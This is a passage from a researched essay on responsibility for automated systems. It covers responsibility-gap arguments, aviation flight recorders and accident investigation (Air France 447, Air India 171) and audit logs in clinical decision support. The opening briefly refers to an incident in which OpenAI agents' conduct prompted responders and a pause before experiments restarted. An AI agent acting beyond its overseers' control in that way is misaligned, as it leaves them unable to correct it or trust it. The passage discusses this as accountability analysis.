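They reject the idea that one tool, such as explainable AI or a new liability law, could close all four gaps. They propose designing systems, and the organisations around them, for meaningful human control, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. On that view, a log is useful when someone has the job of reading it and the power to stop the machine. At OpenAI, the responders on 27 June had read enough of the evidence to identify the message board, so the remaining gap was one of active responsibility.

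Others deny that there is a gap. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless, like many accidents, or the indirect fault of the people who designed, built, sold or regulated it. They think we should worry instead about machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable. Deborah Johnson (2015) argues that whether anyone answers for a machine depends on choices people make while developing it, including whether to assign that duty in advance. Daniel Tigard (2021) adds that blame is only one way to hold someone responsible, and that people can still ask for an answer or demand a change even when nobody could have predicted the harm.

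The deniers have the stronger argument when somebody chose to run the machine and could have learned about the risk, as in the pump case and probably at OpenAI. Their position is harder to accept when nobody is to blame for a harm. John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did, find no suitable target, and may settle on a scapegoat. The model judges in Du and Chen's tests showed the same pattern, naming a culprit for every accident.

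Denying that there is a responsibility gap also does not identify who is responsible. There may be hundreds of people who "could have learned about the risk", and the evidence of which of them did is usually in the company's own files. METR's timeline records that on 7 July "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments". That is enough to hold the company responsible, but not to identify a person or role that anyone could ask about the decision.

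## Flight recorders and aviation accident investigation

OpenAI held its agents' logs and decided which parts of the episode outside investigators could examine. An airline has much less control over the evidence after a crash. The law requires it to fit its aircraft with crash-resistant recorders, and a state investigation authority takes charge of them. International rules require that authority to find out why the accident happened without assigning blame. Courts and families must then work out who was responsible, partly from evidence that investigators collected for a different purpose.

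### What the two recorders capture

An airliner's *flight data recorder* stores measurements from its systems, and its *cockpit voice recorder* stores sound. Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, carried both when it crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's safety investigation authority, recovered the recorders from the seabed and presented their contents in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

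The data recorder held about 1,300 parameters, such as airspeed, altitude and the positions of the controls, for at least 25 hours. The voice recorder held at least two hours of sound, with higher-quality tracks from the pilots' own microphones for the last 30 minutes. Both recorders overwrite their oldest material. The flight took off at 22:29 (all times are UTC), but the surviving sound begins at 00:09, so the cockpit audio from the first hour and forty minutes is lost.

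That loss probably made little difference to the investigation of Flight 447. A short recording loop matters more when a damaged aircraft lands safely and its power stays on. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the voice recorder overwrote the audio of the event before anyone switched it off. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, now requires 25 hours of audio on large airliners that entered service in 2021 or later.

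A flight data recorder samples each parameter at a fixed rate instead of recording it continuously. American rules require it to sample vertical acceleration eight times a second but airspeed only once. If a recorder samples a warning signal once a second, it has a 40 per cent chance of recording a warning that lasts 0.4 seconds. On Flight 447, two early stall warnings lasted 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, and neither appears in the parameter meant to record them. The BEA found both on the voice recording. It also used the warning sounds to align the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second.

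### Switches, commands and movements

On a modern airliner, computers sit between many of the controls and the parts they move, so an investigator needs separate records of the control inputs, the computers' commands and the parts' movements.

| What the recorder stores | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a control | How far the sidestick moved | What the pilot asked for |
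| Command | The movement that the computer ordered | How the software interpreted the request |
| Movement of an actuator | The angle of the elevators on the tail | Whether the machinery carried out the command |

A mismatch between a recorded input and the recorded response points to a fault between them. To look for such a fault on Flight 447, the BEA fed the pilots' recorded stick movements into a simulation of the flight-control computers and compared the results with the recorded movements of the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The simulated and recorded movements matched until the end of the flight. A screw recovered from the tail was also in the position the data indicated. This is strong evidence that the aircraft responded to the sticks as its designers intended.

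Other parameters were easier to misread. A *flight director* uses two crossbars on the pilot's main display to show how to steer. The recorder stored whether the crossbars were visible, not whether anyone had pressed the buttons that turn the system off. The BEA inferred that nobody had, because the crossbars on the two pilots' displays changed at almost the same moment. The recorded airspeed normally came from the left-hand display, but if that reading became invalid, the recorder switched to the right-hand one without marking the change. Someone who did not know this could assume that one pilot had seen an airspeed that only the other had seen.

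A recorded switch position is also an inference. The recorder receives an electrical signal from the switch, and that signal may be the same whether someone moved the switch, its lock broke or a contact was faulty. This became the central difficulty in investigating the Air India crash of 2025.

### Annex 13 and protected recordings

ICAO's standards for accident investigation are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. Flight 447 crashed in international waters, so France led because the aircraft was registered there. The countries of the airline, designer and manufacturer can also take part, and their representatives may bring advisers from those companies.

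Annex 13 restricts the use of certain records for purposes other than accident investigation. These include cockpit voice and image recordings, witness statements, private medical information, and the investigators' analysis and opinions. The restrictions cover investigators' analysis of flight data but not the raw data.

Before a court can obtain a protected record, the authority designated by each country must find that the court cannot determine a material fact without it. The authority then weighs the benefit of disclosure against the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the current investigation and future ones. It also considers how the court would use the record, whose interests would suffer, and whether the record suggests gross negligence or intent. Even if a court obtains a cockpit recording, the country must keep the sound and images from the public.

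A court applying the test may release one record of an accident and withhold another. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road at the Shoreham air show in England, killing eleven people. The pilot survived. Sussex Police asked the High Court for material that the accident investigators held. The court released film from cockpit cameras but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators, because doing so might discourage other witnesses from speaking freely. Prosecutors charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

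### The case for separation, and the objections

The usual reason for keeping safety investigations separate from trials is to encourage witnesses to speak candidly. A pilot or mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read the interview has reason to say little, and an unreported fault could cause another fatal accident. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the statements that witnesses withhold.

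A better-documented advantage of safety investigations is speed. The BEA made its first recommendations about Flight 447 in December 2009 and published its final report in July 2012. The French courts did not convict anyone until May 2026. An investigator can recommend a change because a cause is probable, while a criminal court has to be sure. Under European law, a safety recommendation also creates no presumption of blame, so the BEA could ask for better training without proving that the old training was negligent.

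Prosecutors object that when the crew is dead, the voice recording may be the only account of what happened in the cockpit. Families object that the manufacturer's experts can take part in the investigation while relatives have to wait for its results. Annex 13 gives some rights to countries whose citizens have died, including access to the facts that investigators have approved for release, but this is much less than a party to a lawsuit would get.

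People can also misread an investigation's findings. The BEA sums up the Flight 447 accident as a sequence of six events, five of which are things the crew did or failed to do. A second list, of the factors that explain those events, deals largely with training, cockpit displays, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Someone who reads only the first list will think that the BEA blamed the pilots, even though the report's opening page says the investigation was not meant to assign blame.

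Courts can still have access to flight recordings when the safety investigation is separate. When the BEA read the recorders in May 2011, an officer of the judicial police and a court expert attended. At the criminal trial in 2022, the judges listened to the cockpit recording in a closed session.

### Air France 447: what the crew saw and heard

*Pitot probes* are small tubes on an aircraft's nose that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. On Flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked them. The captain had gone on a rest break eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The less experienced one, in the right-hand seat, was flying.

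The false speed readings disconnected the autopilot and removed the aircraft's normal protection against stalling. In a *stall*, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The recorders gave the BEA this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the co-pilot on the right takes control and raises the nose, and the stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
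| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the co-pilot on the right applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 02:12:17 | The co-pilot on the right lowers the nose; the warning soon starts again |
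| 02:14:28 | The recordings end |

The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, the same measurement that wrongly triggered MCAS on Lion Air 610. The computers were designed to reject this measurement whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the stall was by then extreme. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped again.

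When the stall warning was silent, the aircraft could have been flying normally or deep in a stall, so the warning would have failed Degani and Heymann's test for displays.

The warning's silence helps explain why the captain could not work out what was wrong, but the warning's design does not explain how the stall began. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds without a break before it stopped, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to save the aircraft by the time the captain came back.

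The BEA ran another simulation for the start of the stall and found that without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The simulation is valid only until 02:10:54, when the aircraft left the conditions covered by test flights. But that period includes the climb and the first seconds of the long stall warning, so the simulation is good evidence that without his inputs, the stall would not have begun when it did.

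It is harder to say why he made them, or why he did not react to the warning. Neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. The BEA offers several possible reasons:

- An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, so the crew may not have registered another noise.
- The two brief warnings at the start may have made the longer one seem false.
- The co-pilot may have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learned to associate the shaking that comes before a stall with excessive speed as well, although on the A330 only a stall produces it.
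- The crossbars on his display were at times telling him to climb.

The recorders cannot show which of these is right. Even "we've lost the speeds" is ambiguous. The BEA notes that the speaker may have meant the airspeed itself or the reference speeds that the display normally marks beside it.

Earlier incidents reveal more than guesses about what the two dead pilots were thinking. The BEA studied other A330 and A340 flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising. Those crews had often doubted the stall warning too, and none seems to have used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. The BEA concluded that other crews might well also fail to respond to the first, brief warnings. Because trained crews commonly make this mistake, one crew's carelessness is a poor explanation for it.

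This argument does not cover everything that happened on Flight 447, because the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight paths. But neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Their simulator exercise was set just after take-off and produced no warning messages. On the night, the computers detected that the speeds disagreed, but no message on the screen made this clear to the pilots.

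### What the recorders missed

The data recorder recorded the speeds shown on the left-hand display and a standby instrument, but the pilot who was flying sat on the right, so the BEA had to reconstruct his speed reading from messages stored in other computers. For about 43 seconds, it could give only a range of possible readings. The recorder also did not store the positions of the crossbars, so the BEA recalculated them, with some uncertainty.

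The recorder did not store the positions of the co-pilot's crossbars, so nobody can be certain from the recording alone whether he was following them at each moment. The BEA also could not tell whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot or had cleared messages from the warning screen. It recommended that regulators require recorders to store the crossbars' positions and the flight information displayed on both sides of the cockpit.

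The recorders' sound beacons were built to last at least 30 days, but the search took 23 months and ended at a depth of 3,900 metres. Until then, the BEA relied largely on floating wreckage and on maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically. It took one of those messages to mean that the crew had selected a particular display mode, but the data recorder later showed that they had not.

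The voice recorder had cracked components, and the manufacturer's software at first produced tracks that were a few dozen seconds too short and out of order. The BEA read the memory chips one by one and rebuilt the files. A recording that needed this much repair would be easy to challenge in court if only one side had handled it, which is a good reason to have outsiders present during the work.

### The criminal case against Air France and Airbus

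Investigating judges dropped the criminal case in 2019, but an appeal court revived it in 2021, and both companies went on trial for involuntary manslaughter the next year. Air France was accused of not training its crews for iced-up probes despite the risk, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently about the probes or to ensure suitable training. LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, an Associated Press report, adds that the AP's own investigation had found that Airbus knew of problems with this type of probe from at least 2002.

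In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash (ETV Bharat, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026). They remained liable under civil law (Bir, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, 2026).

This combination looks odd but follows from the different standards of causation. Suppose that better training would have given the crew a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the stall. A French civil court can award damages for the loss of that chance. A criminal court needs a definite causal link, and it cannot convict if there was a 40 per cent chance that the passengers would have died anyway. (The percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones.)

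The prosecutors asked for the charges to be dropped at the first trial, but they later appealed against the acquittal and, on 26 November 2025, asked the appeal court to convict. On 21 May 2026 the court convicted the companies, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

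Much of the BEA's evidence supports the judge's point about the causal chain. The industry knew that ice could block the probes, and crews had repeatedly failed to use the right procedure when it happened. Airbus and Air France had already begun to replace the probes, and the first aircraft received new ones on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. On this view, the pilots' mistakes do not break the link between the companies' faults and the deaths, because better training and warnings were meant to prevent such mistakes.

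"Solely" makes more sense as a judgment about who should answer for the crash than as a claim about its causes, which would be harder to reconcile with the BEA's report. The co-pilot's inputs were necessary for the stall, and Airbus continues to blame the crew's conduct. The European regulator had also examined the icing incidents and decided not to make new probes compulsory, which gives the companies at least a partial excuse. Two pilots helped cause the crash, but it does not follow that they should share the blame with the organisations that never trained them for the emergency.

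LatestLY reports that both companies said they would appeal again, Airbus to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand. No executive was on trial, and the court found the companies responsible without deciding which people inside them should have acted. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and leads the Brazilian victims' association, said he wanted to see the people who ran the companies at the time in prison.

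### Air India 171: two switches and no record of what moved them

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed moments after leaving Ahmedabad for London. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published its preliminary findings a month later.

Each engine has a fuel switch with two positions, RUN and CUTOFF. According to the AAIB, the recorder showed both switches moving from RUN to CUTOFF about a second apart, at around 08:08:42, three seconds after the aircraft left the ground. The engines lost thrust. The first switch returned to RUN after about ten seconds and the other about four seconds later. The engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The recording ended at 08:09:11.

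One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB paraphrased this exchange without identifying the speakers. It also did not establish why the switches had moved (NDTV Profit, *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Newspapers have printed claims from unnamed people about who said what, but nobody outside the investigation can check them, so they are no basis for judging either pilot.

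The loss of thrust is evidence that the fuel stopped flowing, so a recorder fault alone cannot explain the data. A pilot may have moved the fuel switches on purpose or by mistake, a mechanical fault may have let them move, or an electrical fault may have sent the same signal to the recorder and the fuel system without the switches moving.

The one-second gap does little to distinguish between these explanations. If a recorder samples each switch once a second and the two changes appear in consecutive samples, the real gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds. The return to RUN is easier to explain if the switches had physically moved and someone moved them back, though a temporary electrical fault might also have cleared by itself.

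The conversation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a recording of what each pilot said leaves several explanations open. The pilot who asked the question may have seen the switches in CUTOFF, or he may have seen only a message or the falling engine speeds and drawn his own conclusion. The pilot who denied it may have been telling the truth, lying, or unaware that he had moved the switches.

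A pilot has to lift each fuel switch over a stop before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to move the switch while the stop works. In 2018 the American regulator warned that some airlines had found switches on Boeing 737s with this lock disengaged, and it recommended checks on other models, including the 787. The checks were optional, and Air India had not carried them out. After the crash it inspected the switches on its Boeing fleet and reported no faults. This result is reassuring about the design, but it does not establish the condition of the switches on the aircraft that crashed.

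The Federation of Indian Pilots wants the AAIB's investigation to cover the aircraft's full technical history, with independent specialists examining it before anyone draws conclusions. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* reports the federation's claim that the aircraft had a serious electrical failure in January 2022. The federation does not argue that this failure necessarily contributed to the crash. Its request is reasonable because an unexamined fault would leave doubt about the investigators' conclusions, and checking one that proves irrelevant would take them only some time.

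The captain's father, Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, alleges that AAIB officials implied during a visit to his home that his son had cut off the fuel. He has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. In July 2026 the AAIB told the court that it had carried out a *psychological autopsy*, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews with people who knew them. This may help investigators assess whether a deliberate act was likely, but it cannot show who, if anyone, moved a switch. Interviewers who know about the crash may also mistake ordinary behaviour for signs of trouble.

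The petitioners also object to who is on the investigation team. Their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, alleged that three of its five members came from India's aviation regulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Air India AI 171 Crash*. If so, the team might have to assess its members' own employer, for instance on whether the regulator should have made the switch checks compulsory. The AAIB maintains that its work is independent and follows Annex 13 (Prokerala, *Ahmedabad plane crash*, 2026).

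The final report had not been published by 30 November 2026, when Business Standard still described the investigation as at an advanced stage. On 18 November the Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, had told the Supreme Court that it was "at the fag end" and asked for two to three more weeks. Earlier estimates had already slipped. In July the AAIB had expected to finish a draft around October and send it to the other countries involved. Under Annex 13 they normally have 60 days to comment, so a draft sent at the end of October could still be under review in late December.

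The Supreme Court has put the request for a separate inquiry on hold until it sees the report. According to the Free Press Journal, the next step depends on whether the report is "well-merited and accepted". If the report identifies a cause that the recorders do not show, the judges will presumably want to know what other evidence supports that finding.

### Cockpit image recorders

A camera pointed at the instrument panel and controls could have filled many of these gaps. After Flight 447, the BEA recommended that ICAO require passenger aircraft to carry one that shows the whole instrument panel. It complained that many similar recommendations over the previous ten years had produced no real progress. American investigators had been asking for cockpit cameras since 2000.

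The Air India crash is a stronger example. A camera covering the fuel switches could have shown whether they moved and whether a hand moved them. It might have cleared both pilots within days, or shown which of them had acted. It would not have shown why, and people would also have speculated about any glance or hesitation on film.

Pilots' unions object to cockpit cameras mainly because of privacy. They doubt, with some reason, that the legal protections would hold. In 2011 a French author published a transcript of the Flight 447 voice recording, including parts that the BEA had left out of its own reports, and the BEA condemned the disclosure. Film of someone's last minutes would be even more tempting to publish. In the Shoreham case, a court released cockpit film to the police but protected the pilot's interviews. The BEA accepted that the risk was serious, and when it recommended cameras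 it also called for very strict rules on who could view the images.

Some unions argue that money would be better spent on recording more data than on cockpit cameras. This is a good argument for Flight 447, where recording the right-hand display and the crossbars would have answered most of the BEA's questions without filming anyone. But more data would not help much with Air India 171, where the recorder already stored the switch positions. A third signal from the same switches might reveal an electrical fault, but it could not show who moved them.

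A cockpit camera that takes one picture a second can miss a quick movement, and the cockpit may be too dark at night for a clear view. The images can also lead to hindsight bias, because a viewer who knows which switch mattered will watch only that switch.

ICAO has adopted part of the idea. Large aircraft whose designers applied for approval from 2023 onwards must record what the cockpit screens show and how the crew operate the switches. Manufacturers can do this with a camera or by storing the data directly. They can position a camera to leave out the pilots' heads and shoulders, which would address much of the privacy objection while still showing a hand on a switch. But the rule does not apply to older designs, including the A330 and the 787, which airlines will be flying for decades.

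## Clinical decision support

Nearly everything hospital staff read, order or give to patients passes through an electronic health record that keeps a log. Much of the software in that record also gives advice, and is known as *clinical decision support*. An interaction alert warns a doctor that two drugs are dangerous together. A dose check compares an order with the usual range for the patient's weight. A risk score estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image-reading software marks a suspected bleed or tumour on a scan.

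Clinicians can usually override the advice of a decision support system. If they do and the patient is harmed, the dispute is often about what the clinician saw, why she rejected the advice, and whether a careful colleague would have done the same.

### What the health record logs

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996, requires American hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any system that holds electronic patient information (45 CFR 164.312(b)), but it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. Federal certification rules for health record software require the log to show who did what to which patient's data and when, and the software must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log. Providers need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly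 Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

ONC, the federal office that writes the certification rules, proposed in December 2025 to remove the criterion on audit reports along with the other privacy and security criteria, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's year-end moves mark a strategic pivot in federal health IT policy*. The American Hospital Association replied that this could unfairly shift risk and cost from developers to hospitals (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, kept the criteria. Removing them would not have changed HIPAA's own requirement.

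The log was originally meant to protect privacy by helping a hospital catch an employee who reads a neighbour's file. Malpractice lawyers also use it to check when clinicians wrote the notes in a patient's chart. A note timed at 14:00 may turn out to have been written that evening, after the patient had collapsed. In *Vargas v Lee* (2019), a New York appeal court ordered a hospital to hand over its log because the log could be directly relevant to the care a patient received after an operation.

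A log of this kind answers some questions much better than others.

| Question in a lawsuit | What the log usually holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor see the test result? | User, patient, page opened, time | Whether she scrolled down to the abnormal value |
| Did the software warn her? | Name of the alert, time, her response and stated reason | The alert's wording and size, and what else was on the screen |
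| What risk did the model report? | Often a score and a time | The model's version and the inputs it used |
| When did she write the note? | Time of each edit | What she knew before she wrote it |

Omitting the model version from the log matters most for risk scores. A hospital may recalculate a score every few minutes, and the vendor may revise the model several times a year. No expert can rerun the calculation without the version and the inputs. Alerts that the hospital has switched off are even harder to trace because they may leave no log entry. The stated reason for overriding an alert is also weak evidence, because a busy doctor may pick the first reason on the list to dismiss the alert.

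### The overdose at UCSF

In July 2013 a 16-year-old named Pablo Garcia, who had a rare immune disorder, went into hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a colonoscopy. He normally took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. That night he got 38½. The fullest account is Wachter's *The Overdose* (2015), a series by Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the same hospital, who interviewed the staff involved. The error developed in these steps:

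1. Garcia weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for anyone under 40 kg. A junior doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 5 × 38.6 = 193 mg.
2. The tablets contained 160 mg. Because the difference was more than 5 per cent, policy did not let the pharmacist round the dose himself, so he sent the doctor a text message asking her to order 160 mg.
3. She reopened the order and typed 160. The software had gone back to milligrams per kilogram, so it calculated 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.
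4. An overdose alert appeared on her screen, and she dismissed it.
5. The pharmacist was expecting a corrected order. He got an alert too, dismissed it and approved the dose.
6. A robot counted out and packed the tablets.
7. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, scanned the barcode, and the system confirmed the number.

The doctor made a mode error, much like the one in the invented pump case. She typed the number the pharmacist had asked for into a field with the wrong unit. Wachter wrote, in a passage reprinted in Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read*, that the process "never could have happened in the age of paper". He is right about this error, because on paper she would have written the unit with the number, as "160 mg". But paper also led to many errors, including misread handwriting and misplaced decimal points.

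Levitt, the nurse, was the only person in the chain who saw the tablets in front of a patient. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme. The barcode scan then resolved her doubt. But the scan compared the drug with the order, which was wrong, so it gave her no independent evidence that the dose was right. Garcia had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

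The log of this event would have made the staff look very bad, because it would show an order for 160 mg/kg, two dismissed overdose warnings and a nurse who gave every tablet. The best evidence of what the doctor meant was a text message, which a health record may not contain. The log also would not show that, by Wachter's account, the alert for a thirty-eightfold overdose looked much like the alert for a trivial one. It would not show that UCSF had chosen not to set a firm upper limit on doses, partly because its patients with rare diseases or in drug trials sometimes need unusual amounts.

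### Alert fatigue and override rates

Wachter's figures help explain the two dismissals. UCSF's pharmacists handled about 350,000 medication orders a month, and the software raised an alert on nearly half, which is more than 5,000 alerts a day. Doctors received about 17,000 alerts a month. The hospital had already switched off thousands of the alerts in the drug database it had bought. Staff who see so many harmless warnings get into the habit of dismissing them, which researchers call *alert fatigue*.

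Override rates are high almost everywhere. A review of 23 studies by Tahmina Poly and colleagues (2020) found average rates between 46 and 96 per cent, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Felisberto and colleagues put the rate for drug interaction alerts at about 90 per cent. These rates do not by themselves show carelessness, because many overrides are appropriate. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2018) had experts review overrides among hospital inpatients. Doctors had overridden 73 per cent of the alerts, and the reviewers judged about 60 per cent of those overrides appropriate. By that judgement, doctors wrongly overrode roughly 29 per cent of all alerts (0.73 × 0.40).

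In an intensive care study led by Adrian Wong (2018), inappropriate alert overrides were associated with 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 for appropriate ones. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because reviewers who know that a patient was injured may be more likely to judge the override inappropriate.

The obvious remedy, an alert that doctors can't dismiss, can delay treatment that patients need. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the same antibiotic that Garcia took. Doctors gave up the dangerous order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had received necessary treatment too late. That risk gave UCSF a reason to be reluctant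 to set firm limits, though it hardly applies to a limit at ten or twenty times the normal dose.

Override rates also change how an investigator should read a single log entry. If 95 per cent of a doctor's colleagues dismiss the same alert, her own dismissal is better evidence of a fault in the alert than of carelessness on her part. But a common habit can still be negligent. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners could be at fault for having no radios even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry may be behind in its precautions. In a hospital, that reasoning applies to the managers before it applies to the doctor, because they can see everyone's override rates and she sees only her own screen.

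### The medication cabinet at Vanderbilt

The same question came before a criminal court in Tennessee. On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient awaiting a scan. She took out vecuronium instead, which paralyses the muscles, and injected it. Murphey stopped breathing and died the next day.

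Hospitals keep such drugs in electronic cabinets, which open only for drugs on the patient's list unless the nurse uses an override. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, Vaught typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which unlocked a much larger set of drugs, and when she typed "VE" again, the cabinet offered vecuronium. A summary of the case from the University of Florida (2022) adds that she was training a new nurse at the time and clicked on the first drug that appeared.

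Prosecutors based a charge of reckless homicide on the override. The cabinet's record supported their case by placing Vaught at the machine and linking a deliberate act, the override, to the wrong drug. She did not deny any of this. Prosecutors also cited warnings she missed after the override. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to mix, and to put a syringe into the vial she would have had to look at a cap reading "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" (Michigan Public (2022)).

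The record of one override does not show how unusual it was. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, and that the hospital was telling them to use overrides to get around delays and technical problems. She said that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 in three days. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator on the unit, testified that overrides had been common at the time. The defence called Vaught a "scapegoat" for the cabinets' problems (Advisory Board, 2022). The hospital's medication safety officer testified that those problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. The cabinets' logs are the best evidence on this point, since a count of every nurse's overrides that December would show whether overrides were still common after the problems ended.

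In March 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person knows of a risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person should have known of the risk and falls grossly short of ordinary care. On the homicide charge, the jurors apparently accepted that Vaught did not know what she was holding but found that she should have known. She received three years' probation.

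The case for the conviction depends more on Vaught's failure to read the vial's label than on her use of the override. Even if every nurse on the unit used overrides daily, they presumably read the label before injecting. Vaught also left Murphey without watching for a reaction. The override itself was hard to justify, because the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) recommends overrides only when even a short delay would put the patient at risk (AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*), and Murphey's scan could have waited.

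ISMP nevertheless called the verdict a travesty. In ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*, it argues that the prosecution ignored a series of system failures and that the defence never fully explained them to the jury. The cabinet released a paralysing drug after a user typed two letters, could not search brand and generic names together, and stored the drug unsafely. ISMP has asked manufacturers to require five letters, in which case "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. The scanning area also had no barcode reader. A scan catches this kind of error, where the order is right but the drug is wrong. At UCSF, the order itself was wrong and the scan confirmed it.

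Opponents of the conviction also fear that nurses will stop reporting their mistakes. Aviation keeps safety investigations apart from trials to avoid the same problem. Vaught reported her error at once. Vanderbilt did not report the death to regulators at the time and settled with the family out of court. The lead investigator testified at the trial that state investigators had found the hospital had a "heavy" responsibility, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

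Both sides can be right about the facts. A hospital's failures do not reduce a nurse's duty to read a label, and the earlier analysis of causes showed why one party's share of responsibility need not shrink when another's grows. But singling out Vaught is hard to defend, because the evidence against her came from a machine that logs nurses by name, while nobody had to enter a name and a reason when the hospital accepted two-letter searches.

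### Mock jurors, radiologists and AI

A missed finding on a scan involves a different kind of override, because a radiologist can disagree with image-reading software simply by reporting the scan as normal. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects juries. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells such software, both summarise the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,334 American adults to read one of five versions of a short account of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many held the radiologist liable.

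| What the jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row of the table. When the software correctly flagged the abnormality, the share of people who found the radiologist liable was 23 percentage points higher for the bleed and 15 points higher for the cancer than when the software also missed it. Bernstein interprets this to mean that missing something an AI has found could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all. Each cell has only about 130 people, so the smaller differences in the table, including both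 effects of error rates in the cancer case, could be due to chance.

Some of this is fair, because a flag is extra information and someone who ignores it has a weaker claim not to have known. The jurors' response to the error rate is more doubtful. If half of the software's flags are false, a radiologist looking at a flagged scan faces an even chance that the patient is bleeding, which is a very good reason to spend a minute or two looking again. The jurors seem to have taken the figure as a measure of the software's quality instead. Presenting it would probably help the defence unless the plaintiff's lawyer explained what it means for a flagged scan.

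An earlier experiment suggests that juries do not punish every departure from an AI's advice. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care were judged less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

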